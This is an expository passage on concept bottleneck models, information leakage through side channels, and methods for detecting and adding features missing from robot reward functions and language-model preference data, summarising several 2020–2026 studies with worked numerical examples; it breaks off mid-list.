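After a supervisor corrected every concept, a standard concept bottleneck model (CBM) correctly classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet but only 77% of those with unfamiliar feet. Corrections could not close this gap because the list had no entry for the shape of an unfamiliar foot. When the list contained the general concept instead, the figures were 93% and 91%.

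Three other designs pass more information from the image to the decision, so in principle they could make up for the missing concept. With the incomplete list, none of the three beat an ordinary neural network without concepts, which reached 88%.

| Model | No corrections | Up to three concepts corrected | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 77.6% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 85.8% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
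| Probabilistic CBM | 86.1% | 83.3% | 86.1% |
| Energy-based CBM | 74.0% | 74.5% | 84.3% |

The CEM represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score. These vectors contained information about the shape of unfamiliar feet, since a simple classifier trained on robots with such feet could read the shape from the vectors with 99% accuracy. But a classifier trained on familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on unfamiliar ones, depending on the training run. The CEM's own decision model, which had also seen only familiar feet, made little use of the shape information.

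The probabilistic CBM represents each concept by a range of possible vectors. A correction replaces the vector computed from the image with a learned one for "present" or "absent". If the detector can't recognise a concept, these two learned vectors are almost identical. The correction then discards what the model computed from the image and adds almost nothing, which explains why a few corrections lowered accuracy.

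The energy-based CBM uses one encoding of the image both to detect concepts and to make its initial decision. Learning the incomplete concepts made this encoding less useful. When the researchers retrained the model without the concept losses, its initial accuracy rose by 8 percentage points.

They also tested what happens when a supervisor only confirms the model's existing answer, as with the child in the kitchen. They used CBMs whose concept labels came from an image-and-text model instead of people. Replacing the scores with the CBM's own rounded answers lowered accuracy by 11.3 points on the affected robots, and inserting the true labels lowered it by 14.7. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from removing the leaked information, regardless of which value the supervisor entered.

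The effect was even larger on real photographs of 25 bird species. Before any corrections, a model with automatic labels looked far better than one with human labels, with 84.8% accuracy compared to 39.6%. Correcting every concept reduced the first model's accuracy to 44.5% and raised the second's to 70.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

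Constraining the decision model can also make corrections less effective. The researchers required the weight on "has knees" to be zero or positive, although its true weight was negative. A developer might plausibly choose this constraint, since both types of robot can have knees and the detector can't recognise knees. The constraint improved accuracy before corrections because the model stopped relying on a concept that the detector couldn't recognise. But correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8.

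### A side channel for everything else

Instead of letting missing information leak into the concept scores, developers can give it a place of its own. A side channel, also called a residual channel, is an extra set of numbers z(x) that the decision model receives together with the concepts:

decision = f(c(x), z(x))

Nobody names or labels these numbers. Training fills them with whatever helps the decision.

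This creates a problem for interventions. If a supervisor corrects a concept but z stays the same, z may still contain the old mistake. Residual Stochastic CBMs, which Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced, update z as well. They treat the raw concept scores and the side channel as jointly normally distributed. After someone sets the concepts to new values, the expected side channel becomes

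μ_z + Σ_zc Σ_cc⁻¹ (new concept values − μ_c),

where μ_z and μ_c are the original predictions, Σ_cc describes how the concepts vary together, and Σ_zc describes how the side channel varies with them. With one concept of variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5, raising the concept by 2 raises the side channel by 1. With a covariance of 0, the side channel doesn't move.

Marcou and colleagues tested the design on photographs of 200 bird species, first with 112 concepts and then with 22. The accuracies below do not include corrections.

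| Model | 112 concepts | 22 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 68.6% | 64.8% |
| CBM with rounded concepts | 69.6% | 47.9% |
| Stochastic CBM without a side channel | 71.3% | 49.0% |
| CEM | 70.5% | 64.8% |
| Residual Stochastic CBM | 71.8% | 68.2% |

The two models without extra capacity lost more than 20 points when 90 concepts were removed, and the side channel recovered nearly all of that loss. Small differences in the table are weaker evidence. The ordinary network dropped almost 4 points, and removing concepts can't explain that because it doesn't use them. The residual model's lead over the CEM is smaller than this unexplained drop.

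The residual model exceeded 90% accuracy after all 22 concepts were corrected. A linear classifier given only the true values of those concepts reached 84.9%, so the residual model was combining the corrections with information from its side channel. A real supervisor would probably help less than these corrections did. Every photograph of a species in this dataset has the same concept labels, so a "correction" can reveal a feature that isn't visible in the picture.

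How much the model responded to corrections depended on its training. Marcou and colleagues added a loss that penalizes wrong decisions made after every concept is set to its true value. Without this intervention loss, and with 500 numbers in the side channel instead of 20, correcting the concepts barely changed the accuracy. A supervisor of that model could correct every concept and have almost no effect on the decision.

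### Is leakage a defect?

Parisini and colleagues argue that, at least where mistakes are costly, a task isn't suitable for a concept-based model if no sufficient set of concepts is available. They describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts in a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive it looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list. If the model stores that information in the grade, a doctor's correction to the grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to how aggressive the tumour looks.

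*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so banning leakage means accepting inaccurate models. With the 22 bird concepts, a model that also used 500 numbers not tied to any listed concept was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a concept bottleneck model without leakage. The two models detected the listed concepts about equally well. The leaky model also responded to corrections, because its training included a strong intervention loss.

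Its decision model also used the concepts in a similar way. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two training runs of the CBM without leakage. Without the intervention loss, 2.0 matched.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the side channel contains everything about the decision that the input contains and the concepts lack:

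I(decision; z | concepts) ≈ I(decision; x | concepts)

The second, localisation, is that information about a listed concept stays in the part of the model that a correction changes. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models hardly respond to corrections. Another concern is that leakage encourages shortcuts that fail in new situations. Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't try to refute this and treats it as a general problem of neural networks.

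Four months later, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proved that the two conditions aren't enough. Correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as desired. The conditions describe what information the model stores, but they don't restrict what f outputs for a combination that wasn't in its training data.

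Suppose the kitchen robot's detector always misses people standing in front of a bright window. The side channel registers the silhouette, and f learns to stop when it receives "no person" together with a silhouette. During training, f never receives "person" together with a silhouette, so its behavior is unpredictable if a supervisor corrects the concept to "person".

The intervention loss covers the case in which someone corrects every concept, but people usually correct only a few. On bird photographs with 50 concepts, Verghese and colleagues corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Even with the intervention loss, the average loss rose above its starting level at some point in 91.2% of the orders. Adding a penalty for every correction that makes the decision worse reduced this share to 51.4%. This difference could not be seen in accuracy without corrections, which was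 about 78% in every version.

The 91.2% sounds worse than it is because it includes even tiny increases. The largest increase in a sequence averaged 0.0054, and the added penalty reduced it to 0.0004. But these are averages over all the photographs, so a few decisions could still have become much worse.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) addresses leakage by limiting how much information the concept scores can carry, which is less drastic than rounding them. In its tests, accuracy rose steadily as concepts were corrected, while models with rounded concepts started at a much lower accuracy. Limiting the information makes corrections more dependable, but it can't add a missing concept to the list.

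### Why a side channel doesn't make a rule enforceable

Both sides of this dispute mostly judge a model by its task accuracy, before or after corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga makes a good case for leakage by that standard. But task accuracy doesn't show whether a new safety rule can be enforced, because the rule must use a quantity that someone can identify and check. If "child" is missing from the list, g(c(x)) gives children and adults the same value, however much information z contains about them.

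The side channel may not contain the new information either, because sufficiency concerns only the original decision. Details of the beak can help classify a bird, so the side channel may carry them, but it need not record whether the bird is injured. If a new rule forbids handling injured birds, even a perfectly sufficient side channel may not help.

A side channel can also weaken rules about concepts that are on the list. Suppose a doctor requires that streaks never lower the predicted risk of melanoma. In a linear model

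risk score = w·c(x) + v·z(x),

the developer can make the weight on streaks positive. But z may respond to streaks too, and v·z can lower the score by more than the concept raises it. The weight satisfies the rule while the model breaks it.

For listed concepts, a simple way around this is to add a separate check that can override the decision, for example by stopping the arm whenever "person within reach" is 1, whatever f recommends. The side channel then can't interfere, and safety depends on whether the detector reports people correctly. The same check for children requires someone to add a detector for them first.

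A developer could try to build that detector from the side channel, using labelled pictures of children. However, although the CEM's vectors contained the shape of every unfamiliar foot, classifiers trained on familiar feet sometimes did worse than chance at identifying it. A detector trained on children standing in a kitchen could likewise fail on a child crawling under the table.

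## How can a missing feature be detected?

A developer can add a detector for children only after noticing that the list of features lacks one. A missing feature leaves signs in how people correct, rate and compare what a system does. Developers can look for those signs while the system learns, and they can test for some gaps before anyone uses it. A good fit or a confident posterior doesn't rule out a gap, because a proxy can produce a good fit and the posterior covers only hypotheses the system already has.

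### Feedback that no weights explain

Many models of human feedback include a number β for how closely people follow their own preferences. For a demonstrated motion x with feature totals Φ(x) and cost weights θ, the cup robot's model is

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β θ·Φ(x′)),

where the sum runs over all motions x′ the person could have shown. With β = 0 the person picks at random, and with a very large β they always pick the cheapest motion. Developers usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer it along with the weights, and they use the result as a measure of how well the robot can explain the person. They call it situational confidence.

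Suppose only three motions are possible and a set of weights gives them costs of 0, 1 and 2. The table shows how likely each demonstration is under those weights.

| Cost of the demonstrated motion | β = 0.01 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.337 | 0.665 | 0.99995 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.245 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.090 | 0.000000002 |

If the person shows the motion that is best under these weights, a high β fits best. If they show either of the other motions, only a low β fits, which means that under these weights their choice looks almost random. The robot raises an alarm when the most likely β is below some threshold for every set of weights θ.

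Doubling the weight vector θ and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged, so β values are comparable only if all weight vectors have the same length. Bobu and colleagues set this length to 1 and compared 19 weight vectors, each with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

They tested the alarm with 12 people who guided a real robot arm from a shelf to a table. When the task was to keep the cup away from the laptop, which the robot had a feature for, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the right weights. When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's own body, which the robot had no feature for, β was low for all weights, and combining the 12 demonstrations made the low estimate more certain. If a robot infers only the weights, extra data can instead make a wrong estimate more certain.

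### Pushes that seem to waste effort

Inferring β and the weights together takes too long while someone is pushing the arm. For such corrections, Bobu and colleagues derived a shortcut that compares the actual push u with u*, the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is how much people dislike effort. The difference in brackets is the effort that achieved nothing the robot can measure.

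For example, suppose the robot's only feature is the height of the cup, a push has a downward and a sideways part, and λ = 1. If someone pushes down with strength 3 and accidentally pushes sideways with strength 0.5, the wasted effort is 9.25 − 9 = 0.25, so β̂ = 4. If they push down with strength 3 and sideways with strength 4, the wasted effort is 25 − 9 = 16, so β̂ is about 0.06. The sideways push may have moved the cup away from their face, but the robot has no feature for that, so it counts the effort as wasted.

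To learn which values should count as low, Bobu and colleagues collected corrections from 12 more people, telling each person what to correct. They could then estimate the probability p that the robot's features explain a new correction, and scale the usual update by it:

θ′ = θ − αp(Φ(pushed path) − Φ(planned path))

Earlier, a push away from the person also happened to lower the cup, which raised the cost weight on distance to the table from 1 to 1.2. With p = 0.1, the weight would rise only to 1.02.

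A robot that always trusts corrections can behave erratically. In one example, the robot's only feature was distance to the table, but the person kept turning the cup upright. With a fixed β, the robot treated each correction as being about height, and its path began to oscillate. When it estimated β instead, it changed the feature's weight very little and moved smoothly, though the cup still wasn't upright because the robot had no feature for orientation.

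A further study compared the two methods with 12 participants and four tasks. In two tasks the robot arm carried a cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. Regret was the difference between the feature totals of the robot's path and those of the desired path. When the feature was missing, estimating β led to significantly lower regret (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the extra caution made no significant difference to regret (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they didn't feel that the robot understood the task any better.

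These results show that the robot did less damage by misreading people, but not that it met the new requirement. Ignoring a correction can be dangerous when the requirement concerns safety. For example, a robot might rightly conclude that it can't explain why someone is pushing its arm away from their face, and then continue on its old path. Bobu and colleagues suggest discarding such input in assistive tasks and stopping to ask in collaborative ones. Stopping to ask seems the better default whenever the correction might be about someone's safety.

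### When a low β doesn't appear

Detection can fail when a known feature is correlated with the missing one. In another version of the demonstration experiment, people again kept the cup away from their body, but the starting position was different. Some of their paths also stayed clear of the laptop. After one of these paths, the robot's confidence that the person cared about the laptop was high. Other people moved the cup around their body and straight past the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low β for all weights. With all 12 demonstrations combined, confidence was low overall, though slightly higher for the laptop.

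The alarm is weakest when the proxy is good, which is also when the usual checks fail. It worked on the combined data because people happened to take different routes. If the laptop and the person had been in line in every demonstration, the data would not have seemed odd.

A more flexible reward makes this worse, because some version of it will fit almost any single demonstration. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem. They expect that a robot with an expressive reward would need many varied demonstrations to reveal that no single hypothesis fits them all.

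β can also be low when no feature is missing. When people had to keep the cup close to the table, the robot's formula favoured lowering it to table height at once and keeping it there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature. All 12 demonstrations together did reveal the right weights. A low β can therefore mean that the robot has a wrong model of how people act, and the method can't distinguish this from a missing feature.

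### Different answers in the same state

If a person's answers depend on something the system can't represent, they will seem inconsistent. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) use this inconsistency as a sign of a missing feature. Their example is a delivery robot that sometimes asks a person for permission to act. Suppose the person approves half of its requests to open a closed door. Once the robot takes the door's size into account, it finds that the person always approves light doors and always refuses heavy ones.

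They call a state indiscriminate if, for some action, the robot can't predict any response with a probability above 1 − δ. The threshold δ must be larger than the rate at which people respond inconsistently by mistake. The robot then looks for a discriminator, which is an unused feature that explains the difference:

1. Pick an indiscriminate state that the robot has encountered often enough.
2. Rank the unused features by how strongly they correlate with the person's responses there.
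3. Train a new model of the person's responses that includes the best candidate.
4. Keep the feature if the new model predicts held-out responses clearly better and makes no other state indiscriminate.

In a simulated campus, the robot started with only the amount of traffic at a crosswalk and whether a door was open. The simulated person also considered visibility at crosswalks, the size of doors and whether they opened by pushing or pulling. To make the search harder, Basich and colleagues added irrelevant features that were correlated with these. In one building, for instance, a door's colour correlated perfectly with its size. The person gave a random response 5% of the time. The robot analysed a state only after encountering it at least 30 times.

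When the robot travelled between random rooms, it found the relevant features and added none of the decoys. In nearly all states, it eventually chose the amount of autonomy that would have been best if it had known the person's responses exactly. A robot that couldn't add features improved on this measure by only a few percentage points.

On a single fixed route, however, the robot never detected that it was missing a feature for crosswalks. It crossed at only one, and a crosswalk's visibility never changed in the simulation. The person's answers there were therefore consistent and gave the robot no evidence that visibility mattered. It would have learned to predict the same answers at a blind corner with the same traffic.

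Rare dangers are also hard to find this way. Suppose the person answers wrongly 5% of the time, and a hidden hazard changes the right answer in one visit out of 50. The most likely response still has a probability of about 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.93. With δ = 10%, this would never trigger the search, however often the robot visits. With δ = 6%, it would trigger the search, but so would two ordinary mistakes in 30 visits to a state without any hazard. In the earlier example with 100 situations, the laptop and the person went together in all but one of the 50 cases in each group.

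Basich and colleagues prove that no state stays indiscriminate in the long run, provided that the robot and the person share the same finite set of possible features, the person is consistent, and the robot encounters every combination of state and action often enough. The guarantee depends on the needed feature already being in the robot's sensor data. A robot that lacks this data, for example because it has no camera, could still discover that people give conflicting answers, but it couldn't find the cause and might adopt a correlated feature as a proxy. They acknowledge that a proxy can cause trouble wherever the correlation doesn't hold.

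### A hidden feature or no settled opinion?

People can also be inconsistent because they have no firm view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that ratings used to train language models often reflect no genuine preference, because people make up an answer on the spot or read the same question differently. In two datasets, they found that the inconsistency systematically leaned in one direction. Excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who took all of this disagreement as evidence of missing features could spend a long time looking for features that don't exist.

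Repeating the question can help to show whether a feature is missing or the person has no settled view. Suppose two recordings of a robot have identical feature values, and a person approves one and rejects the other. The developer could mix both recordings into a longer series and show each one ten times. If the person approves the first recording every time and the second one never, the features leave out something that matters to them. If they approve each about half the time, they probably have no settled view. They might remember their earlier answers, so the repetitions should be far apart.

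Language models rarely produce the same response twice, so developers usually can't measure disagreement by counting conflicting ratings of identical text. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) estimates it instead. The paper defines hidden context as anything that affects people's feedback but is absent from the data used to train the preference model. This includes missing features of a response and differences between raters, such as their values or instructions.

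The paper proves that ordinary preference learning combines such hidden contexts by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 70% of raters judge three responses by helpfulness and 30% by safety, and the model has no information about which group a rater belongs to. A response's score within a group is the share of the other two responses that it beats.

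| Response | Score among the 70% | Score among the 30% | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed but dangerous | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Less detailed and safe | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The dangerous response wins, and no one could tell from its single score of 0.70 that every rater who considered safety put it last. Distributional preference learning predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one number. A wide range suggests that the ratings depend on something missing from the model's inputs, and a system could then avoid responses that might score very low. In the paper's experiments with chatbots, the method identified hidden context and significantly reduced the models' vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a model.

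A wide range still doesn't reveal what is hidden. If none of the raters had thought about safety, they would all have given the dangerous response high scores.

### Building a collision on purpose

When a developer already knows the new requirement, they don't have to wait for people to give confusing feedback. They can try to build a collision directly:

1. Take a situation in which the system meets the requirement.
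2. Change it so that the system violates the requirement, leaving everything else as similar as possible.
3. Compute the system's features in both versions.
4. If the features are identical, no function of them can express the requirement.

A single pair of situations that differ in safety but have the same feature values shows that a feature is missing. For the cup robot, moving the person closer while leaving the arm in place gives such a pair. A developer can test a concept list by replacing an adult in a scene with a child, or a rubric by adding a dangerous dose to a good answer. These tests don't require training data or weights.

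With continuous features, the values may be very close without being identical. Suppose the features of the two versions differ by a distance d, the required rewards differ by Δ, and the model's output can change by at most L per unit of distance. The outputs then differ by at most Ld, so the errors on the two versions add up to at least Δ − Ld, and the larger error is at least

(Δ − Ld)/2.

If two inputs are d = 0.01 apart, their correct outputs differ by Δ = 1, and the model's output changes by at most L = 10 times the change in its input, then the model is wrong by at least 0.45 on one of the two inputs. A steeper model could do better, but it would also magnify any sensor noise of around 0.01. A network's activations are rarely this close together, so a probe can instead be tested on examples where the likely confound is reversed, which serves a similar purpose.

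Failing to find a collision is weaker evidence than finding one. If a developer checks 300 randomly chosen pairs that differ on the requirement and none collide, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such pairs collide. This bound applies only to situations like those in the sample, and a developer who never imagines a child crawling under the table will not build a pair that includes one.

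A robot that chooses its own questions is unlikely to find collisions, which are pairs of motions with the same features. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues choose the pair of motions that should reveal the most about the weights when a person compares them. Comparing two motions with the same features reveals nothing about the weights, so the robot will choose almost any other question first. In the version that tells people which features to focus on, the same is true of every pair that matches on those features.

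Developers could deliberately add a few such pairs to the questions. Suppose a person sees ten different pairs with equal features and picks the motion farther from their body every time. The robot's model gives each motion in these pairs a 50% chance of being picked, so under the model the probability of this result is 1 in 1,024, and lowering β doesn't change it. An erratic person would be unlikely to choose so consistently, so the test works even where situational confidence can't separate noise from a missing feature.

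### Judgements that no weights can fit

A set of comparisons can rule out a weighted sum even if it contains no collision. If a person prefers motion a to motion b and makes no mistakes, the weights must satisfy

w·(φ(a) − φ(b)) > 0.

Every comparison adds one such inequality. Suppose a person compares motions of equal speed and always picks the one that stays farther away from them. Each pair of numbers gives one motion's totals for the table feature and the laptop feature.

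| Comparison | Preferred motion | Rejected motion | Difference | Requirement on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (30, 0) | (20, 10) | (10, −10) | 10w₂ − 10w₃ > 0 |
| 2 | (15, 5) | (35, 5) | (−20, 0) | −20w₂ > 0 |
| 3 | (40, 20) | (30, 10) | (10, 10) | 10w₂ + 10w₃ > 0 |

Adding the three left-hand sides gives 0, but a sum of three positive numbers can't be 0. So no weights fit all three judgements, although each pair has weights that fit it. For example, w₂ = −1 and w₃ = −2 satisfy the first two.

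The same argument works for any number of features. By a standard theorem about linear inequalities, either some weights satisfy all the comparisons, or the differences add up to zero when multiplied by some non-negative numbers that are not all zero. A linear program can determine which case holds. If no weights work, at most k + 1 of the comparisons are enough to prove it, where k is the number of features. A developer can then look at those few comparisons and ask the person what they were paying attention to.

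A contradiction proves only that no weighted sum of the features fits. In the example, all six motions have different feature values, so a nonlinear function of the two features could still rank each preferred motion above the rejected one. The developer might need a richer model, as in Objectworld, so they should search for collisions before concluding that a feature is missing.

A single mistaken answer can also produce a contradiction, but developers only need to check the comparisons in the proof. Suppose 3% of answers are wrong, and developers ask each of the three questions three times and take the majority answer. If the mistakes are independent, there is about a 0.8% chance that any of the three majority answers is wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency leans in one direction, so the mistakes may not be independent, and repeating a question doesn't remove a shared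 bias.

A large feature set makes the test less sensitive. With k features, some choice of weights fits almost any k comparisons, even if the answers are random. For 2k comparisons with random answers, such a choice exists half the time. Twenty random answers would almost certainly reveal a contradiction for a robot with three features, but a reward model with 1,024 features would have an even chance of fitting 2,048 of them perfectly. When the features include a good proxy for the missing one, the answers are easier to fit than random ones, so the developer would need even more comparisons.

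### Looking for features that nobody listed

Someone can build a collision only if they know the requirement. When nobody knows it, the remaining option is to search people's feedback for patterns. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this with sparse autoencoders, using pairs of responses that are each labelled with the one a person preferred.

1. Turn each response into a vector with a text-embedding model, and subtract one vector from the other.
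2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has 32 entries, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
3. Show a language model five pairs that strongly activate an entry, and have it describe how the responses differ.
4. Keep the description only if it predicts the entry's activity on other pairs.
5. Use logistic regression to measure how each entry affects people's choices, controlling for the length of the responses.

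Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets. The table shows how some of the discovered features changed a response's chance of winning.

| Dataset | The response... | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31% |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34% |
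| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7% |

LMArena collects votes from users of a public website. These users strongly disliked refusals, so they often favoured toxic answers. Once the researchers had found this feature, they relabelled the harmful examples, and a reward model's safety score rose by 37% with no loss in general performance.

On average, the discovered features achieved 67% of a standard reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices. In one dataset, 60.4% of people's written explanations for their choices matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones.

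To find what an existing reward lacks, a developer could adapt the last step by controlling for that reward as well as for length:

P(person prefers A) = σ(a + bz + cx)

Here σ turns any number into a probability, x is the difference between the two responses in the existing reward, and z is their difference in a discovered feature. If b is clearly different from zero, people's choices depend on z in a way that the reward doesn't capture. If b = 0.5, for example, one extra unit of z multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.65. The cause could be a missing feature or a wrong weight on an existing one, so the developer would still have to compare z with the features already in use.

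Language models can also propose explanations directly. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) ask a model to suggest principles, such as "select the more polite output", that would explain individual comparisons. They group similar principles and test how well each one predicts the choices in the data. In one experiment they reversed people's choices, so a standard model judge agreed with only 27% of them. A judge given principles derived from 65 of these reversed comparisons agreed with 66% of the choices in a separate set.

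### What the data cannot reveal

A search through feedback can find only features that differ between the responses. Movva and colleagues call these a dataset's measurable preferences. If both responses in every pair give medical doses without a source, no analysis of people's choices between them can show whether people care about sources. The delivery robot had the same problem with its single crosswalk.

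How developers generate the responses therefore matters a great deal. For two of the datasets, people received the same instruction to start conversations about values. In PRISM, which sampled responses from 21 language models, the responses differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model answered at all. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values, and these differed more in content. A developer can run the first four steps of the method before paying for ratings, and write new responses if an important difference is missing.

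Some differences are present in the text but lost in the embedding. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. An answer with the correct dose and one with a dose ten times too high might have nearly the same embedding, even if doctors always chose the correct one.

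These methods can also miss rare features. With only 32 entries, the autoencoder has to concentrate on common differences, and adding more entries mostly produced redundant ones. Findeis and colleagues by default discard principles relevant to less than 10% of the comparisons. This is sensible for summarising a dataset, but it would usually exclude a rule about poisoning or overdoses. Developers looking for safety requirements would do better to search a collection of dangerous cases, where such features are common.

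Sparse autoencoders have also done badly in other tests, but Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that those tests used the wrong tasks. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used a sparse autoencoder's entries did no better than classifiers that used the original activations. In another, simple prompting was better at making a model include a chosen concept. In both cases the researchers named the concept first. Peng and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders for listing concepts that nobody has specified, which a classifier for a named concept can't do.

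The distinction is convincing up to a point. An autoencoder's entries contain no more information than the activations it learned from, so it has no natural advantage in detecting a known concept. But one of the two main successes Peng and colleagues describe is earlier work by Movva and others, and success here only means finding some useful concepts, which is much easier than finding all the important ones. The London boroughs missing from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary show how incomplete such a list can be. Developers should build pairs or train a classifier when they have a specific requirement, and use a sparse autoencoder to look for requirements nobody has thought of.

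### Searching a known list

In the recent paper *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues solve a different problem that sounds similar. They detect underspecified features from how much they vary between demonstrations. If someone is careful about the laptop, their motions might pass it at 48, 50 and 52 centimetres, a variance of 4. If they ignore their distance to a person, that distance might be 20, 50 and 80 centimetres, a variance of 900.

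Since some features naturally vary more than others, the researchers first simulate demonstrators who pay attention to different combinations of features. This shows how much each feature varies when people attend to it and when they don't. After a language model removes features that seem irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple, the robot compares the variances in the real demonstrations with these reference values to estimate which set of features people most likely neglected. In simulation, asking for new demonstrations of the detected features worked almost as well as knowing which features had been neglected.

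But the robot calculates variances only for features on its list. If distance to a person isn't on the list, no variance can reveal that it's missing. The robot might even ask about the wrong feature. Someone who takes detours around people will pass the laptop at varying distances, and the robot could mistake this for inattention to the laptop.

Merker and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people and a real robot arm. Whenever the robot named a missing feature, it was the right one, so the study tested the value of asking and not the detection. In one condition, the robot only showed people the motion it had learned, and they had to work out what was wrong. Participants often misidentified the feature the robot had failed to learn, even though they had heard all four goals of the task beforehand. It is probably even harder to notice a missing feature that nobody has listed.

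## What can be done once a feature is known or suspected to be missing?

The most direct response is to add the feature. Until then, a system can act more cautiously in situations its designers never tested. Developers can also prepare for requirements they can't foresee by making the reward easy to change.

### Teaching a robot a new feature

Suppose someone pushes the cup robot's arm away from their face, and the robot finds that no weights explain the push. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, have the robot ask the person to teach it what is missing:

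1. The person places the arm where the missing feature is strong, such as right in front of their face, and moves it away until they are comfortable. This movement is called a feature trace. They repeat it about ten times in different directions.
2. A small neural network reads the raw positions of the robot's joints and of nearby objects, and learns a feature φ₄ that falls from about 1 to about 0 along each trace.
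3. The robot adds φ₄ to its list with a weight of 0.
4. It returns to the push it couldn't explain, uses it to update the weight on φ₄, and plans a new path.

Step 2 trains the network by comparing every pair of states in a trace, using the same formula as for people's choices between motions but with φ₄ in place of the reward. Training pushes φ₄ to be higher for the earlier state in each pair. It also pushes φ₄ towards one value at the start of every trace and towards another at the end. A trace of 39 states, the average in the experiments, contains 741 pairs. Ten such traces, plus the 90 comparisons between their starting points and between their end points, provide about 7,500 training examples.

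Traces also cover states that a good demonstration avoids. For example, someone who wants hot coffee kept away from their face would not hold it there when demonstrating the task, but a trace starts with the coffee there.

### How well does the teaching work?

The researchers compared their method with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network on demonstrations of the whole task. In each of three tasks, the true reward depended equally on one known feature and one unknown feature, which was the distance to the table, a laptop or a person. The deep network also received the known features, and its demonstrations contained more states than the traces did.

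At 10,000 random arm positions, the reward learned from traces was closer to the true reward than the deep network's was, whatever the amount of data (p < 0.0001). It also led to better motions between 100 pairs of start and end points (p = 0.0001). The deep network did not improve steadily as the number of demonstrations rose to ten. It might have caught up if given many more demonstrations, but collecting them takes effort.

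An expert who knew the algorithm provided those traces. In another study, 12 people without that experience taught the same three features in a simulator by dragging the arm with a cursor. Their features were far more accurate than an untrained network (p < 0.0001) and not significantly worse than the experts' features (p = 0.096), although a real difference could easily go undetected with only 12 people. Rewards built on these features still outperformed the deep network, which had learned from expert demonstrations on a real arm.

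The study leaves out two difficult steps. The researchers told participants which feature to teach, and experts supplied the corrections that set its weight. All participants also had a technical background. In later work, Bobu and colleagues had people teach every feature from scratch, then combined the features. The method usually beat deep inverse reinforcement learning, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features.

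### Learning a feature from choices

To provide a trace, a person must know what is missing and be able to show it. Someone who just feels uneasy around the robot may not know where to start. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) ask people only to choose between pairs of motions.

They tested this with 15 drivers and a simulated car. The original reward had four features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. Each driver made 100 choices, and a neural network learned one additional feature from them. On 75 new pairs, the extended reward predicted the choices of 14 of the 15 drivers better than the original did, by 2% to 21%.

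For every driver but one, the best-scoring trajectory under the extended reward stayed on the road and avoided collisions. The original features already predicted the remaining driver's choices better than anyone else's, and the extended reward brought no improvement. Adding an unnecessary feature can therefore do harm.

What the network learned was also hard to name because it combined heading, speed, collision avoidance and staying on the road, and so overlapped with all the original features. A developer could not write a rule about it, just as they could not write one about the side channel of a concept model. A feature taught from traces, by contrast, has a clear intended meaning, which someone can test by moving the arm.

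The choice of questions limits this method too. Katz and colleagues generated pairs by finding the best motions for different weights on the four original features. If a driver cared about something that rarely differed between those motions, 100 choices would provide little information about it.

### Correcting a preference model in words

For systems that handle text, people can sometimes simply say what matters to them. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, use a language model to propose the features:

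1. The language model gives reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses them into a short list of named dimensions, such as "privacy" or "emotional depth".
2. It judges which options score higher on each dimension.
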